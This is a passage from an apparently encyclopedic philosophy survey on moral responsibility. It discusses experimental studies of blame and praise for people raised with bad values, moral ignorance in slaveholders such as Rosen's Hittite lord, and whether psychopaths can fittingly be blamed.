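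If a bad moral upbringing makes people less responsible, it might reduce praise for Huck as well as blame for JoJo. Faraci and Shoemaker tested this with two more groups, of 85 and 83 people, who read about the same two upbringings, but this time Tom goes against his moral beliefs and helps the man up. On a 1 to 7 praise scale, New Orleans Tom got 4.28 and bayou Tom got 5.40, again a highly significant difference. Growing up with racism was associated with less blame for spitting on the man and more praise for helping him.

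This matters for Wolf because her sanity condition applies to praise as well as blame. Readers seem to have seen Tom's childhood as an obstacle he overcame. If they had thought it left him unable to recognise moral reasons, they should have seen his good deed as a fluke and given him little credit for it. If his childhood was only an obstacle, it would be strange to say that the bayou Tom who spits on the man lacks the ability altogether, since he had the same childhood and holds the same beliefs.

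Wolf could accept much of this. She thinks that someone who does the right thing for the right reasons shows that he has the ability to do it, so she could praise the bayou Tom who helps. She could add that the Tom who spits has less of this ability than most people and so is less to blame. But the story doesn't say why Tom helps. Faraci and Shoemaker left this open on purpose and acknowledge that he might have changed his mind by accident or under some nonrational influence. If so, Wolf would have no reason to praise him.

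The praise ratings are also hard to interpret because New Orleans Tom is an odd comparison for Huck. He had a good moral education, rejected it and then did one decent thing. Readers may have given him only 4.28 because they held his chosen racism against him. Nobody read about a Tom who was taught to respect everyone, kept that belief and helped the man up as a matter of course, so we can't tell whether readers gave bayou Tom more praise because of his upbringing or New Orleans Tom less because of his choices.

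### How hard it was to see

Faraci and Shoemaker explain both results by extending their earlier proposal that JoJo is less blameworthy the harder it would be for him to learn better. They call this the difficulty hypothesis. Bayou Tom gets less blame for spitting on the man because it would have been hard for him to see that he shouldn't, and more praise for helping because he saw what was right despite the difficulty.

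On this view, the two results are more similar than they look. Blame and praise are opposite ends of a single scale, and Tom's bad upbringing moves him toward the praise end whatever he does. He gets less blame if he spits on the man and more praise if he helps.

Tom's difficulty concerns what he notices, not his willpower. Faraci and Shoemaker compare it to the drawing that can look like either a duck or a rabbit. Someone who has always been taught that it is a duck may struggle to see the rabbit, and we would be impressed if another person with the same training saw it quickly. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, by contrast, knows what he should do but has to fight a craving.

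Wolf might reply that difficulty is the same thing as incapacity. Faraci and Shoemaker answer that capacity would then have to come in degrees, since readers still gave bayou Tom substantial blame and praise. Wolf already accepts that capacity comes in degrees.

Robbins, Alvear and Litton (2021), in *Good deeds and hard knocks*, tested whether hardship makes good deeds seem more praiseworthy when nobody has taught the person bad values. In one experiment, 348 participants read about Jane, who regularly did something kind, such as giving up her subway seat. They rated how much praise she deserved on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average was 3.96 if her parents had been cruel and 3.36 if they had been loving. An experiment with 400 participants had a similar result. In a third, with 226, people gave a volunteer at a homeless shelter more credit if he had been abused as a child than if they knew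 nothing about his childhood.

The researchers had expected people to think that the volunteer's good deeds took more effort if he had suffered as a child. But people rated his effort almost the same whatever his childhood was like, and he did not seem to need more self-control either. This is a problem for the idea that people admire those who try harder, but less of a problem for Faraci and Shoemaker's hypothesis, which is about seeing what is right. The volunteer's abusive childhood might have left him less generous, but nothing suggests that it kept him from seeing the value of feeding homeless people.

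### The presumption of goodness

For a later paper, *Good Selves, True Selves*, Faraci and Shoemaker gave the four Tom stories to 307 people online and also asked them how far Tom's action "expressed his true self – the person he really is deep down inside".

| Tom's upbringing and action | Rating | 2014 average | Later average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned equality, spits on the man | Blame | 6.68 | 6.6 |
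| Learned racism, spits on the man | Blame | 5.40 | 5.5 |
| Learned equality, helps the man | Praise | 4.28 | 4.3 |
| Learned racism, helps the man | Praise | 5.40 | 4.9 |

The blame ratings were similar to before, but the gap in praise was only about half as large, and Faraci and Shoemaker were no longer sure it was real. They suggest that difficulty may reduce blame without increasing praise. Blame can lead to harsh treatment, so people may look harder for reasons to withhold it than for reasons to withhold praise.

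Participants also thought that spitting on the man expressed bayou Tom's true self less than New Orleans Tom's. They made no such distinction when Tom helped. These answers statistically accounted for part of the pattern in praise and blame, which suggests that people blame bayou Tom less partly because they think the racism isn't really him. But the same people gave both ratings, so those who had already decided to blame Tom less might then have said that he wasn't really like that.

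The psychologists George Newman, Joshua Knobe and colleagues argue that people tend to believe everyone is good deep down. One of their studies, described by Faraci and Shoemaker, was about Mark, an evangelical Christian who believes homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. Among liberals, 57 per cent thought only his feelings expressed his true self, compared with about 26 per cent of conservatives. People's views about someone's true self seem to depend partly on what they themselves think is good.

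If readers think about JoJo this way, their judgments undermine Wolf's use of the case. She needs them to agree that his cruelty comes from his deep self and to excuse him anyway. But a reader who thinks there is a better JoJo underneath his father's teaching could excuse him because the cruelty does not express who he is, and a deep-self theorist could accept that reason. This better JoJo is still not a deep self in Frankfurt's or Watson's sense, since both JoJo and bayou Tom identify with their cruelty. The results suggest that ordinary people have some kind of deep-self theory, though perhaps not one a philosopher has defended.

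Faraci and Shoemaker doubt that people always assume others are good. If they did, they should have been quicker to credit New Orleans Tom for helping than to blame him for spitting, but they gave him 4.3 for praise and 6.6 for blame. One could reply that spitting on someone is worse than helping him up is good, so Faraci and Shoemaker also point to Knobe's experiments about a company chairman who doesn't care how his policy affects the environment. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally if the policy harms it, but not that he helped it intentionally if the policy helps it.

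Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that people give a wrongdoer the benefit of the doubt when something outside him could explain what he did. Bayou Tom has such an explanation in his upbringing, but New Orleans Tom does not. People reading a survey lose nothing by being generous in this way. Faraci and Shoemaker suspect that the difference in how people judge the two Toms might disappear if people imagined themselves as the man on the ground and said how angry they would be.

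### Hearing about Robert Harris

Psychologists have also studied reactions to Harris himself. Gill and Zungu (2023), in *What do other people think he deserves?*, analysed responses from 520 students who discussed his case in small groups. All of them heard how he murdered the two boys, and most then heard how his childhood had deformed his character. Each group included a research assistant posing as a student, who stayed neutral, argued for ignoring Harris's past, or argued for giving it great weight. Afterwards the students gave their own opinions in separate rooms.

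When the assistant stayed neutral, students who had heard about Harris's childhood felt about half a standard deviation less outrage than those who had heard only about the crime. They also felt more compassion. Arguing that Harris's past should count reduced outrage further, but arguing that it should be ignored did not bring the outrage back.

Students who knew about Harris's childhood were no less likely to think he could have restrained himself, unless the assistant had argued his case. Knowing about it did change how far they thought he had freely made himself the kind of person he was. Michael Gill and Stephanie Cerce found the same pattern in six earlier experiments, which Gill summarized for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). The wrongdoers ranged from an arrogant intellectual to a multiple murderer. People who learned their life stories were less keen to see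 them suffer, but no less keen to press them to improve.

Other researchers had found that mock jurors gave little or no weight to an abusive childhood. Gill and Cerce thought this was because those studies presented the abuse only as suffering, without explaining how it had shaped the offender. In their experiments, how much people blamed an office bully was unrelated to how much they thought he had suffered. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* reports that people also blamed the bully less when his parents had spoiled him. This makes the results relevant to JoJo, who was his father's favourite.

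These findings fit Watson's "No wonder!" better than the idea that people simply feel sorry for Harris. If people blame a killer less because his history explains his character, then Owen's painful childhood illness should do little to reduce his blame, since it had nothing to do with why he killed someone. Compassion may work differently. Gill, Andreychik and Getty (2021), in *Those who ignore the past are doomed…to be heartless*, found that people who generally explain character by life history tend to be more compassionate and to blame less. The compassion was linked to a belief that past suffering lies behind bad behaviour, while the reduced blame was linked to doubts that people create their own moral character. These were correlations, but they suggest that compassion and reduced blame can have separate sources.

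If people excuse Harris because he did not create his own character, they are using a reason that Wolf rejected because it would excuse everyone. But they don't seem to apply it consistently. Philip Robbins and Paul Litton found that people blamed criminals more when their mental disorder was genetic than when it came from their environment, according to Palo Alto University's *I was Born this Way*, even though nobody chooses their genes. People may think of genes as part of who the criminal is and of a bad upbringing as something that happened to him. Robbins gives a similar explanation of his later work with Fernando Alvear. The Association of American Universities reports that he thinks people see adversity as pulling someone away from who he is deep down.

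Normative competence may still matter to ordinary blame. Gill and Zungu asked whether Harris could have controlled himself, but not whether he could appreciate why the boys' lives mattered, and a student could answer yes to the first question and no to the second. They mention another experiment that comes closer to testing moral understanding, in which an offender's life story reduced blame less when he told it himself. People expected someone who understood how his past had affected him to have a better grasp of why his conduct was wrong. We would expect this result if people consider moral understanding when they blame someone.

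### Can surveys settle the question?

Wolf could reply that she had in mind a man who cannot recognise that torture is wrong, and that no version of the story told the students JoJo was like this. A student who blamed JoJo, assuming he could have worked out that torture is wrong, might still agree with Wolf that he would be blameless if he couldn't. A better test would be to tell readers that JoJo is unable to learn this, ask whether they believe it, and then ask about blame. But people find such an inability hard to believe, as Faraci and Shoemaker found in their classes.

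"Blameworthy" may also mean different things to different readers. Faraci and Shoemaker point out that someone could use "blame" to mean contempt for a person's character, criticism of his judgement or anger at his lack of regard for others. A student who gave JoJo a 6 might only have meant that he is a horrible man. Wolf could agree and still deny that anyone may fairly hold JoJo to account.

Even clear and widespread intuitions may be mistaken. In one experiment that Gill and Zungu describe, white participants who blamed Black people for racial disparities blamed a violent offender less because of his life story if he was white, but ignored the story if he was Black. In another, people who had argued for the defence later gave an offender's history more weight in their own opinions than people who had argued for the prosecution. In *Being true to your true self*, a post for Oxford University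 Press, Shoemaker allows that what ordinary people think about responsibility "might just be irrelevant" to theorising about it.

But Wolf can't dismiss the surveys on that ground and still rely on her readers' reaction to JoJo. If many readers blame him, she needs a reason why they shouldn't. She could argue that it is unfair to blame someone for ignoring a reason he had no way of seeing. That argument doesn't depend on how many people agree with her about JoJo, but it works only if he had no way of seeing the reason he ignored.

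## Slaveholders and others raised in societies with bad values

JoJo and Harris had extraordinary childhoods, but most people who have taken part in great wrongs did not. Wolf extends part of her verdict on JoJo to some of them, such as the slaveowners of the 1850s, the Nazis of the 1930s and many male chauvinists of an earlier generation. They believed their actions were acceptable, and their societies may have made that belief inevitable.

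Lack of normative competence is harder to use as an excuse for a slaveowner than for JoJo. The slaveowner's parents may have loved him and taught him to be honest and to care for the sick. He could probably recognise many moral reasons and missed only those that concerned his slaves, so any lack of normative competence was limited to one part of his life. He also learned his values in much the same way as everyone else, and if that excuses him, it may also excuse much of what people do today.

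Philosophers mostly discuss such people as cases of moral ignorance, which is not knowing that a kind of act is wrong, rather than not knowing the facts about what one is doing. Some philosophers think this ignorance excuses people even if they were able to learn that the act was wrong.

### Rosen's Hittite lord

Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, argues that moral ignorance excuses in the same way as factual ignorance. His best-known example is a lord among the Hittites, a people of the ancient Near East. Hartford (2019), in *Moral and Factual Ignorance*, quotes Rosen's description of the lord, who buys and sells human beings, makes them work without pay and separates families to suit himself. The lord believes he is entitled to do this, and would have acted differently if he had not believed it.

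In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, Harman (2011) explains why the lord's ignorance is purely moral. His society saw slaves as people captured in battle, not as an inferior race, and everyone agreed that being a slave was awful and could happen to anyone. The lord is therefore not mistaken about any relevant fact. But nobody has ever suggested to him that slavery is wrong, and he thinks about morality as much as any ordinary person.

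Rosen doesn't deny that the lord acts wrongly. In some early notes, Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, calls the difference between a wrong act and a responsible agent the crucial distinction in this area. His argument begins with an ordinary excuse. In Harman's version, Anne spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee, thinking it is sugar. If she isn't to blame for her mistake, she isn't to blame for poisoning him. Rosen generalises from cases like this:

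1. A wrongdoer either knows at the time that he has most reason to act differently, or acts from ignorance.
2. If he acts from ignorance, he is to blame for the act only if he is to blame for the ignorance.
3. People don't directly control what they believe. So he is to blame for his ignorance only if he is to blame for something earlier that led to it, such as failing to ask questions or ignoring advice.
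4. Either he knew that this earlier conduct was wrong, or he was ignorant of that too, in which case step 2 applies again.
5. So all blame must trace back to something he did while knowing that he should not.
6. In cases of moral ignorance, there is rarely anything of this kind to find.
7. So people who do wrong from moral ignorance are rarely to blame.

Rosen calls knowingly acting against one's own best judgement "clear-eyed akrasia", and the lord's past contains no relevant example of it. Rosen also thinks people normally have no obligation to rethink the uncontroversial principles on which their society runs, so the lord was not careless either. Rosen concludes that he is blameless.

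Michael Zimmerman reached a similar conclusion through an argument about control, which Alvarez and Littlejohn (2017) set out in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*. He argues that a person is culpable only for what she controls, and that she can control her moral ignorance only indirectly, by doing something else that would have removed it. Alvarez and Littlejohn ask why she has to be culpable for her ignorance to be culpable for acting on it. People can be to blame for what they do in a condition they are not to blame for, such as having been born after Moses died.

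Mason (2015), in *Moral ignorance and blameworthiness*, explains Zimmerman's answer. Zimmerman accepts that someone can be to blame for what he does in anger even if he couldn't help being angry, because an angry man can still know that he is doing wrong. Someone who is morally ignorant about an act can't know that it is wrong. This shows how ignorance differs from anger, but the difference matters only if blame requires knowing that one is doing wrong, which Alvarez and Littlejohn deny.

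In 2004 Rosen went further and argued that we can never be confident that anyone is blameworthy, because we can't tell clear-eyed akrasia from similar states. For example, a man may talk himself into thinking an act is fine just before he does it. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, thinks this exaggerates the difficulty. He says he often knows that he shouldn't be eating another bowl of ice cream, and that people who feel guilty while they act usually know better. But he considers the seven steps above a more serious challenge, since they don't depend on doubt about what people were thinking. Even if we are sure what the lord thought, the argument excuses him because he thought it.

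### Choosing not to know

The lord lived off slavery, so he had a motive not to look closely at it. Michele Moody-Adams argued in 1994 that much of the moral ignorance we attribute to culture is "affected ignorance", ignorance that people choose because knowing would be inconvenient. Mason's example is a newspaper editor who tells his reporters to get the story and not to tell him if they are hacking phones. According to Wieland (2017), Moody-Adams thinks the ancient slaveholder's ignorance was affected and that he could and should have known better.

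If she is right about the lord, he may be to blame even by Rosen's standard, because he knowingly kept himself ignorant. So the disagreement is partly about history and psychology. Moody-Adams also suspects our motives for excusing such people. We see them as like us, realise we would have done the same in their place, and find it comforting to conclude that nobody was to blame.

In *Culture and Responsibility*, Benson replies that having a motive for ignorance doesn't show that someone chose it. Aristotle had a motive to leave slavery unexamined, but he examined the arguments for it, rejected the usual ones, and still concluded that some slavery was natural and therefore appropriate. Benson thinks it at least as likely that Aristotle was unable to see the truth as that he was protecting his privileges. Slavery hides evidence about the people it oppresses, and an aristocrat who never worked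 beside slaves would have had little chance to discover what they were capable of.

This defence suits Aristotle better than it does Rosen's lord. Aristotle was apparently wrong about what some human beings were like, which is partly a mistake of fact. The lord makes no such mistake, because he knows that his slaves are people like himself who had worse luck in war.

Benson's other example is a Greek slave who was raised to think of himself as someone else's equipment and accepts that slavery is more or less justified. He is unlikely to have chosen this ignorance for his own advantage. To question slavery, he would first have to see it as a human institution that people could discuss and change, and his upbringing gave him little chance to do so. Benson thinks it would be unreasonable to demand that he work out that slavery is wrong, even if he was strictly able to. Like Faraci and Shoemaker,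 Benson thinks difficulty can reduce blame even when it falls short of inability.

People can also avoid the truth without deciding to. A lord might leave the room whenever a slave wept for her children and never notice that he was doing it. Freedman, in *Knowing Better*, argues that such ignorance can be culpable without being wilful, because it preserves some people's advantages by harming others. But she holds that it is culpable only if the truth is ordinarily and easily knowable, and Benson doubts that this was so in a society where nobody criticised slavery.

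People can have motives other than greed for staying ignorant. *You Oughta Know* discusses meat eaters who feel pangs of conscience and avoid learning more partly because they care about doing wrong. If they were indifferent, they would have less need to avoid the subject. So if the lord did avoid thinking about his slaves, this would be some evidence that he could appreciate the reasons against owning them.

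### Vices and reasonable expectations

FitzPatrick accepts that some moral ignorance isn't chosen, but denies that this makes it blameless. His example is Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. Potter sincerely thinks his methods are aggressive but not wrong. He has lived in the same town as the Baileys and heard their side for years, but he dismisses his critics without considering whether they might be right.

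In FitzPatrick's view, ignorance is culpable when the person could reasonably have been expected to avoid or correct it, given his abilities and social opportunities, but failed to because of akrasia or the culpable exercise of a vice such as arrogance, laziness or incuriosity. Potter meets this condition. He knows in general how to check a belief, since he would never rely on a single group of financial analysts who had an interest in the answer, but he doesn't check his moral beliefs the same way.

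FitzPatrick mostly sets aside ignorance that a whole culture shares, but he says that slavery may have been a hard case for someone in Aristotle's circumstances, and that it makes sense not to blame people who couldn't reasonably have known better. That would probably excuse the Hittite lord. It is much less likely to excuse an American slaveowner of the 1850s, who could hardly have avoided hearing of the abolitionists and had to dismiss what they said, as Potter dismissed his critics. An adult Nazi in the 1930s had mostly grown up before the party came to power, so he had at least met other values. The people in Wolf's examples therefore differ in how strong an excuse they have, even though none of them need have had a brutal childhood.

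Harman objects that FitzPatrick makes moral knowledge sound too easy. Plenty of businesspeople have thought seriously about business ethics, listened to their critics and still reached the wrong view, without any obvious arrogance or laziness. If FitzPatrick blames only those who were careless with their beliefs, he will have to excuse many people he presumably wants to blame. Harman (2019) returns to this theme in a later chapter, *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?*, where she says that smart, thoughtful people trying to live morally still go wrong.

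Mason asks what it means to say that Potter could reasonably have been expected to know better. It could mean that a reasonable person would have known, but that doesn't identify anything Potter himself did wrong. If it means that he had some inkling of the truth, FitzPatrick is relying on a form of akrasia after all. FitzPatrick's point about financial analysts partly answers this, because it appeals to a standard that Potter already accepts and applies elsewhere. Potter can fail to meet that standard without suspecting it.

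### Blame for the belief itself

Harman thinks the lord is blameworthy even if he has managed his beliefs perfectly well. In her view, people have a moral obligation to believe the moral truths that bear on what they do, and are often to blame when they don't. The lord is to blame both for enslaving people and for thinking it permissible. Rosen would derive the first blame from the second, but Harman thinks the lord is to blame for both for similar reasons.

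Harman suggests that the common reason may be a lack of concern, an idea she takes from Nomy Arpaly. Arpaly holds that an act is blameworthy when it comes from caring too little about what is morally important, such as other people's suffering. Someone can care a great deal about doing whatever is moral and still care too little about suffering. Harman adds that believing an act is wrong because it hurts people is a way of caring about their pain. The lord may want very much to be a good man, but his belief that he may sell a child away from her mother shows that he doesn't care enough about either of them.

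On this view, Anne's case does not help to excuse the lord. Anne has no idea that she is poisoning anyone, so nothing in her mind could make her blameworthy. The lord knows that he is enslaving people, and Harman thinks this knowledge is enough to make him blameworthy. In Harman's variation on the case, Alice thinks there is an even chance that the white powder is cyanide and puts it in Bob's coffee anyway. She doesn't know what the powder is, but she is clearly to blame. So if ignorance excuses anyone, it excuses only people who hold a false belief that would make their act permissible if it were true, and a lord who was unsure whether slavery was wrong would have no excuse of this kind.

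Harman gives two replies to the objection that it can seem harsh to blame someone for a belief that all his evidence supported. The first is that people who know the ordinary facts of what they are doing often have enough evidence that it is wrong. The second is that even if the lord's belief was justified, he is still to blame for it, and was unlucky to live in circumstances that made him a morally bad person. But according to Mason, Arpaly thinks that a person whose false moral belief is a rational response to his evidence doesn't have a bad will, and this may be true of ancient slaveholders.

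Mason agrees with Harman's conclusion but not with all of her argument. Harman says the lord could have realised the truth, and that people can be to blame for things that don't occur to them, such as a parent who takes reasonable precautions and still forgets to collect her child from school. Mason replies that we blame such parents because we don't believe they took every reasonable precaution. The lord's ability to realise the truth may show that he ought to have realised it, but blaming him requires something more closely connected with his will. Harman's suggestion about inadequate concern provides this connection, so her case against the lord is stronger if it rests on that rather than on what he could have realised.

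### Do moral and factual ignorance excuse alike?

Rosen holds what he calls the parity thesis, that moral and factual ignorance excuse for the same reasons. Alvarez and Littlejohn defend the opposite view, the asymmetry thesis, that blameless ignorance of fact excuses people in a way that moral ignorance doesn't. A man who extorts money from vulnerable people shows that their interests don't move him, and Alvarez and Littlejohn find it strange to blame him if he thinks extortion is immoral but excuse him if he doesn't. Harman also accepts the asymmetry, and says in a later chapter, *When is Failure to Realize Something Exculpatory?* (2017), that failing to realise a fact sometimes excuses, while failing to realise a moral truth generally does not.

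Hartford thinks that the two sides have confused the question of how ignorance excuses with that of which kinds of ignorance excuse. Her example is Ned, who never tips while travelling in a country where service staff live on tips. If he has never heard of the custom, he isn't to blame for not tipping. Rosen would say this is because he isn't to blame for his ignorance. Theories on which blame responds to quality of will, the regard or indifference toward others that an act expresses, can explain it differently. Ned's failure to tip makes him look rude and selfish, and learning about his ignorance shows us that he isn't.

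If that is how ignorance excuses, the same test applies to moral ignorance. Suppose Ned knows all about tipping but sees no moral reason to tip, and thinks of himself as shrewd. His moral ignorance doesn't make him look any more considerate. Moral ignorance usually fails the test this way, but Hartford argues that it can sometimes pass, citing cases of internalised oppression, in which people accept the values that oppress them. Such false beliefs need not come from malice or indifference.

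Benson's Greek slave seems to be a case of this kind. He and a slaveholder might both believe that slavery is justified. The slaveholder believes he may use other people as he likes, and it is hard to see how he could act on that belief without showing them too little regard. The slave accepts his own mistreatment because of his belief, which shows no contempt for anybody. A quality-of-will theory can therefore blame the slaveholder and excuse the slave without treating moral ignorance as a special category. Rosen would still say that it is unfair to blame the slaveholder for an attitude he had no reason to question.

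### Mason's two kinds of blameworthiness

Mason thinks both sides are partly right because there are two kinds of blameworthiness. Ordinary blameworthiness is close to what Rosen and Zimmerman describe. It applies to people who share our basic moral standards and know, though not necessarily fully consciously, that they are violating them. When we blame people in this way, we implicitly demand that they make amends.

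The second kind, objective blameworthiness, applies to people who have a bad will but don't grasp that what they do is wrong. Their bad attitudes must be their own, meaning connected to what they value, so an impulse that a hypnotist has just implanted doesn't count. When we blame these people, we disapprove of them, sometimes fiercely, and keep our distance, but we don't resent them or expect an apology. Mason thinks this is a form of blame because it treats the person as a bad agent, which is not how anyone thinks of a flood or a virus. Strawson would probably have counted it as part of the objective attitude instead.

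Mason illustrates this with Kleinbart, a character of Rosen's who upsets his wife by telling an embarrassing story at a dinner party. He fails to notice her distress because he doesn't care much about her, although he has always tried to make up for this by being attentive. Rosen thinks it would be unfair to blame him, since he has done nothing deliberately wrong. Mason agrees that his wife can't blame him in the ordinary way, but thinks his wife can blame him objectively, for being a husband who doesn't love her. If his wife then learned that someone had destroyed his love by slowly poisoning him, even this blame would weaken, and she might start to pity him.

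Mason thinks our reactions to JoJo and Harris change in the same way. On her reading, neither grasps what morality requires, so both are open only to objective blame. She suggests that Harris may have lacked the ability to understand the practical force of moral reasons. When we learn how their childhoods damaged them, we see them less as people who act and more as people to whom things have been done. Mason says this moves us further from engaging with them, toward a fully objective attitude, but doesn't excuse them. By contrast, if JoJo's father grew up in a liberal society and seized power in a coup, he would get the full force of objective blame.

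Ordinary blame doesn't weaken in this way. A politician's lonely childhood may help explain why he did something he knew was wrong, but Mason thinks he is just as blameworthy, because his knowledge shows that his upbringing did not damage his moral understanding. So if Hal and Ned, the two car thieves with different childhoods, both knew it was wrong to kill a stranger for his car, she would blame them equally. If neither grasped this, she would blame Hal less, even though their abilities are the same.

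This nearly reverses Watson's later view as Mason describes it, on which a bad childhood makes Harris less accountable but his badness is still attributable to him. Mason argues that the same crime usually merits the same punishment, and that an international court trying JoJo would not be interested in his upbringing. This seems too strong as a claim about punishment in general. Harris's mother and sister testified about his childhood at his sentencing, which would have been pointless if it could not affect the sentence.

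A more serious difficulty concerns people whose wickedness has no known cause. Mason says that we blame them without reservation while their badness remains unexplained, and that discovering a responsible gene or protein would undermine this blame. But there is presumably always some cause, as she admits, and it would be odd if people became less blameworthy whenever scientists learned more about them. She can avoid this by saying that only explanations that cite damage undermine blame. She would then have to say what counts as damage, which is difficult in the case of the Hittite lord, because his society taught him its values in the normal way.

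Mason therefore thinks ancient slaveholders were blameworthy in the ordinary way for some of what they did, and only objectively for the rest. We can also see them partly as products of their environment, because it would have been extremely hard for them to reach the correct moral view, but she does not want this to replace blame. Most of us find it easy to say that we would have waited at a bus stop if we hadn't heard about a strike, but much harder to say that we would have whipped our slaves and sold their children if we had been born into a slaveholding class. She takes our discomfort to show that we think slaveholders were bad people, even if only luck prevented us from being like them.

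Mason has since widened the range of ordinary blame. *Replies to Driver, Johnson King and Markovits* (Mason 2024) defends the account in her 2019 book, on which a person belongs to the moral community once his grasp of morality passes a certain threshold. We can then blame him in the ordinary way even for wrongs he didn't recognise, provided he should have known better. By "should have known better" she means that the basic moral views he already accepts point to a better answer, which he could have reached by trying harder. This brings her closer to FitzPatrick, who also judged Potter by standards Potter accepted.

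JoJo is below the threshold. He could learn to see what is wrong with torture, but only if other people educated him extensively. Most people in the world are above it, including most of those with sexist or racist views, whose prejudices fit poorly with their other beliefs. In 2015 Mason said that an American father in 1952 who educated his sons but not his daughter was only objectively to blame for his mainstream sexism, but on her later account he is probably open to ordinary blame. She doesn't say exactly where the threshold lies. She counts Huckleberry Finn as a borderline case and has no firm view about societies moving from one morality to another.

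The Hittite lord seems to be above the threshold, assuming he loves his own children and keeps his word. Whether he should have known better may depend on which of his acts we are judging. He would have had to imagine a society without slavery to see that slavery itself was wrong, and nobody around him had done so. But he already knew that it was awful to be a slave, and he knew what it would be like to lose a child, so he needed no new moral ideas to see that selling a slave's daughter was cruel when he could have kept the family together.

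## Psychopaths: whether blame needs the ability to grasp moral reasons

The Hittite lord could have seen that it was cruel to sell a slave's daughter, but a psychopath, as philosophers usually describe him, could not. He knows that the mother will suffer and can recite the rule against causing suffering, but neither gives him any reason to stop.

Philosophers mostly discuss an idealised psychopath. Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, follows Nelkin in stipulating that psychopaths are generally rational but "constitutionally incapable of seeing other people's pain as a reason" not to hurt them. Real psychopaths are more varied. Psychologists usually diagnose them with Robert Hare's checklist of twenty items, such as superficial charm, impulsiveness and lack of remorse. Each item scores up to 2 points, and the usual threshold for a diagnosis is 30 in total. Sinnott-Armstrong reports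 in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* that psychopaths make up less than one per cent of the general population but a disproportionate share of prisoners.

The usual excuses for JoJo and Harris rely on the premise that nobody is to blame for ignoring moral reasons he couldn't grasp. The stipulation isolates this premise because the idealised psychopath can't grasp such reasons by definition, whereas JoJo may only be ignorant and Harris may have understood more than he showed. The description also leaves out the psychopath's childhood, so pity for an abused boy can't affect our judgement of the man. If the psychopath is blameworthy anyway, damaged moral understanding doesn't excuse JoJo or Harris either.

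### Contempt without understanding

Suppose a man breaks your arm to get your wallet, knowing it will hurt but not seeing your pain as a reason to stop. Talbert thinks you can reasonably resent him even if he is a psychopath. A psychopath has no grasp of moral standing, so he can't judge that yours is unimportant. But he can judge that your pain is no reason to stop, and Talbert thinks that acting on this judgement can be a form of contempt.

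T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith hold similar views. As Macnamara explains in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*, Scanlon thinks that to blame someone is to revise your attitudes toward him in response to the attitudes his behaviour expressed. You might stop trusting a friend who betrayed you, and this would make sense even if he couldn't see what was wrong with betraying you. For Smith, blame is a kind of protest. A person who mistreats you acts as if you didn't matter, and by blaming him you challenge that. You also seek acknowledgement, which other people can give if he won't. Smith thinks that when we blame the dead slaveholders of the American South, we are asking the living to go on acknowledging what those slaveholders did. Talbert adds that someone may protest just to affirm her own standing, without hoping to change anyone's mind.

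Talbert also compares two people who injure you to get something they want, without considering whether this is justified. One is a psychopath, and the other has ordinary moral abilities but doesn't use them. They know the same facts and have the same motives, and Talbert doesn't see why an unused ability should make only the second person a fitting target of resentment.

One answer is that the unused ability affects what kind of failure it was. If a teacher doesn't respond to a pupil's question, we need to know whether she could hear it before we can say that she ignored him. However, the psychopath is not much like a deaf teacher, because he knows that he is hurting you, though he can't see why it matters. The dispute is largely about whether someone like that can treat you with contempt.

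### Cruelty and kindness

Nelkin thinks you can't. In a 2015 paper she distinguishes a lack of respect from disrespect, and argues that the psychopath shows only the first. Her example, borrowed from Watson's 2011 essay "The Trouble with Psychopaths", is Psychlops, a simple creature whose only practical judgements are about getting tasty things to eat. If it kills you, it acts as if your death didn't matter, but Watson says it is too simple to be malicious and is merely ferocious.

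Watson doesn't think the same is true of human psychopaths. They live among us as colleagues and relatives, they can set themselves against what other people want, and some enjoy causing pain. He thinks this is enough to make them cruel. Nelkin replies that psychopaths are no more able than Psychlops to see other people's interests as reasons, so their greater intelligence doesn't give them more ill will.

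Nelkin supports this with an argument about kindness. Someone with no moral understanding might enjoy seeing other people have a good time in the same way that he enjoys beer and car chases, and might even like entertaining them. Nelkin doesn't think he is kind, because he does nothing for anyone else's sake. She concludes that someone who merely enjoys other people's pain isn't cruel either. Kimberly Ferzan, who reviewed the paper for the legal website Jotwell in 2015, found this its most compelling argument.

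Talbert replies that the example seems persuasive partly because the man is rather seedy. He suggests imagining someone who loves opera and good wine and enjoys giving other people things that improve their lives. We would want more from a husband or a close friend. But if a stranger does us a favour and says it was his pleasure, we don't usually stop being grateful, even if we believe him. Talbert thinks something like gratitude is appropriate because the opera lover is drawn to what we think people ought to be drawn to. Something like resentment would then be appropriate toward the psychopath who enjoys our pain.

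The symmetry between kindness and cruelty is also doubtful, because a selfish motive rules out kindness but not callousness. A surgeon who saves your life only for the fee has not been kind to you, but a man who cripples you only for a fee has been callous. Nelkin could answer that we call the man callous because we assume he could have cared about you. That may be right, but then the case of kindness does little to support her view, because we would already have to agree that callousness requires the ability to care.

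Talbert raises a further problem for Nelkin, who contrasts the psychopath with someone who "is aware of something and still does not care". That person's indifference does seem worse. But someone who can notice a moral reason may not have noticed it on this occasion, and then he isn't aware of it either. If blame requires knowingly rejecting moral reasons, it requires actual moral knowledge, not just competence. Many ordinary wrongdoers would then escape blame, as they do on Rosen's view. Nelkin needs to explain why an unused ability is enough for blame, and the best explanation may be about fairness, not contempt.

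### Is the demand fair?

In R. Jay Wallace's theory, holding someone responsible partly means being ready to sanction him for breaching a demand. Such a sanction seems unfair if he lacked the power to understand the demand and comply with it, just as it would be unfair to fine a man for ignoring a sign in a language he had no chance to learn. Brink and Nelkin's requirement of a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing has a similar basis.

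But the man who broke your arm could have avoided hurting you, and probably would have if a policeman had been watching. He just couldn't have done so out of concern for you. So whether the demand is fair depends on what we are demanding. When we resent someone, as Strawson describes it, we demand some degree of regard, and a psychopath is unable to give that.

Criminal responsibility seems to require less than moral responsibility. Brink argues that moral responsibility requires the ability to recognise and follow moral norms, while criminal responsibility requires the same ability for the norms of the criminal law. Someone who refrains from assault only to stay out of prison still obeys the law against it. It might therefore be fair to punish a psychopath even if it were unfair to resent him. This is less clear if punishment also expresses moral condemnation, because then it includes the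 moral demand he can't understand.

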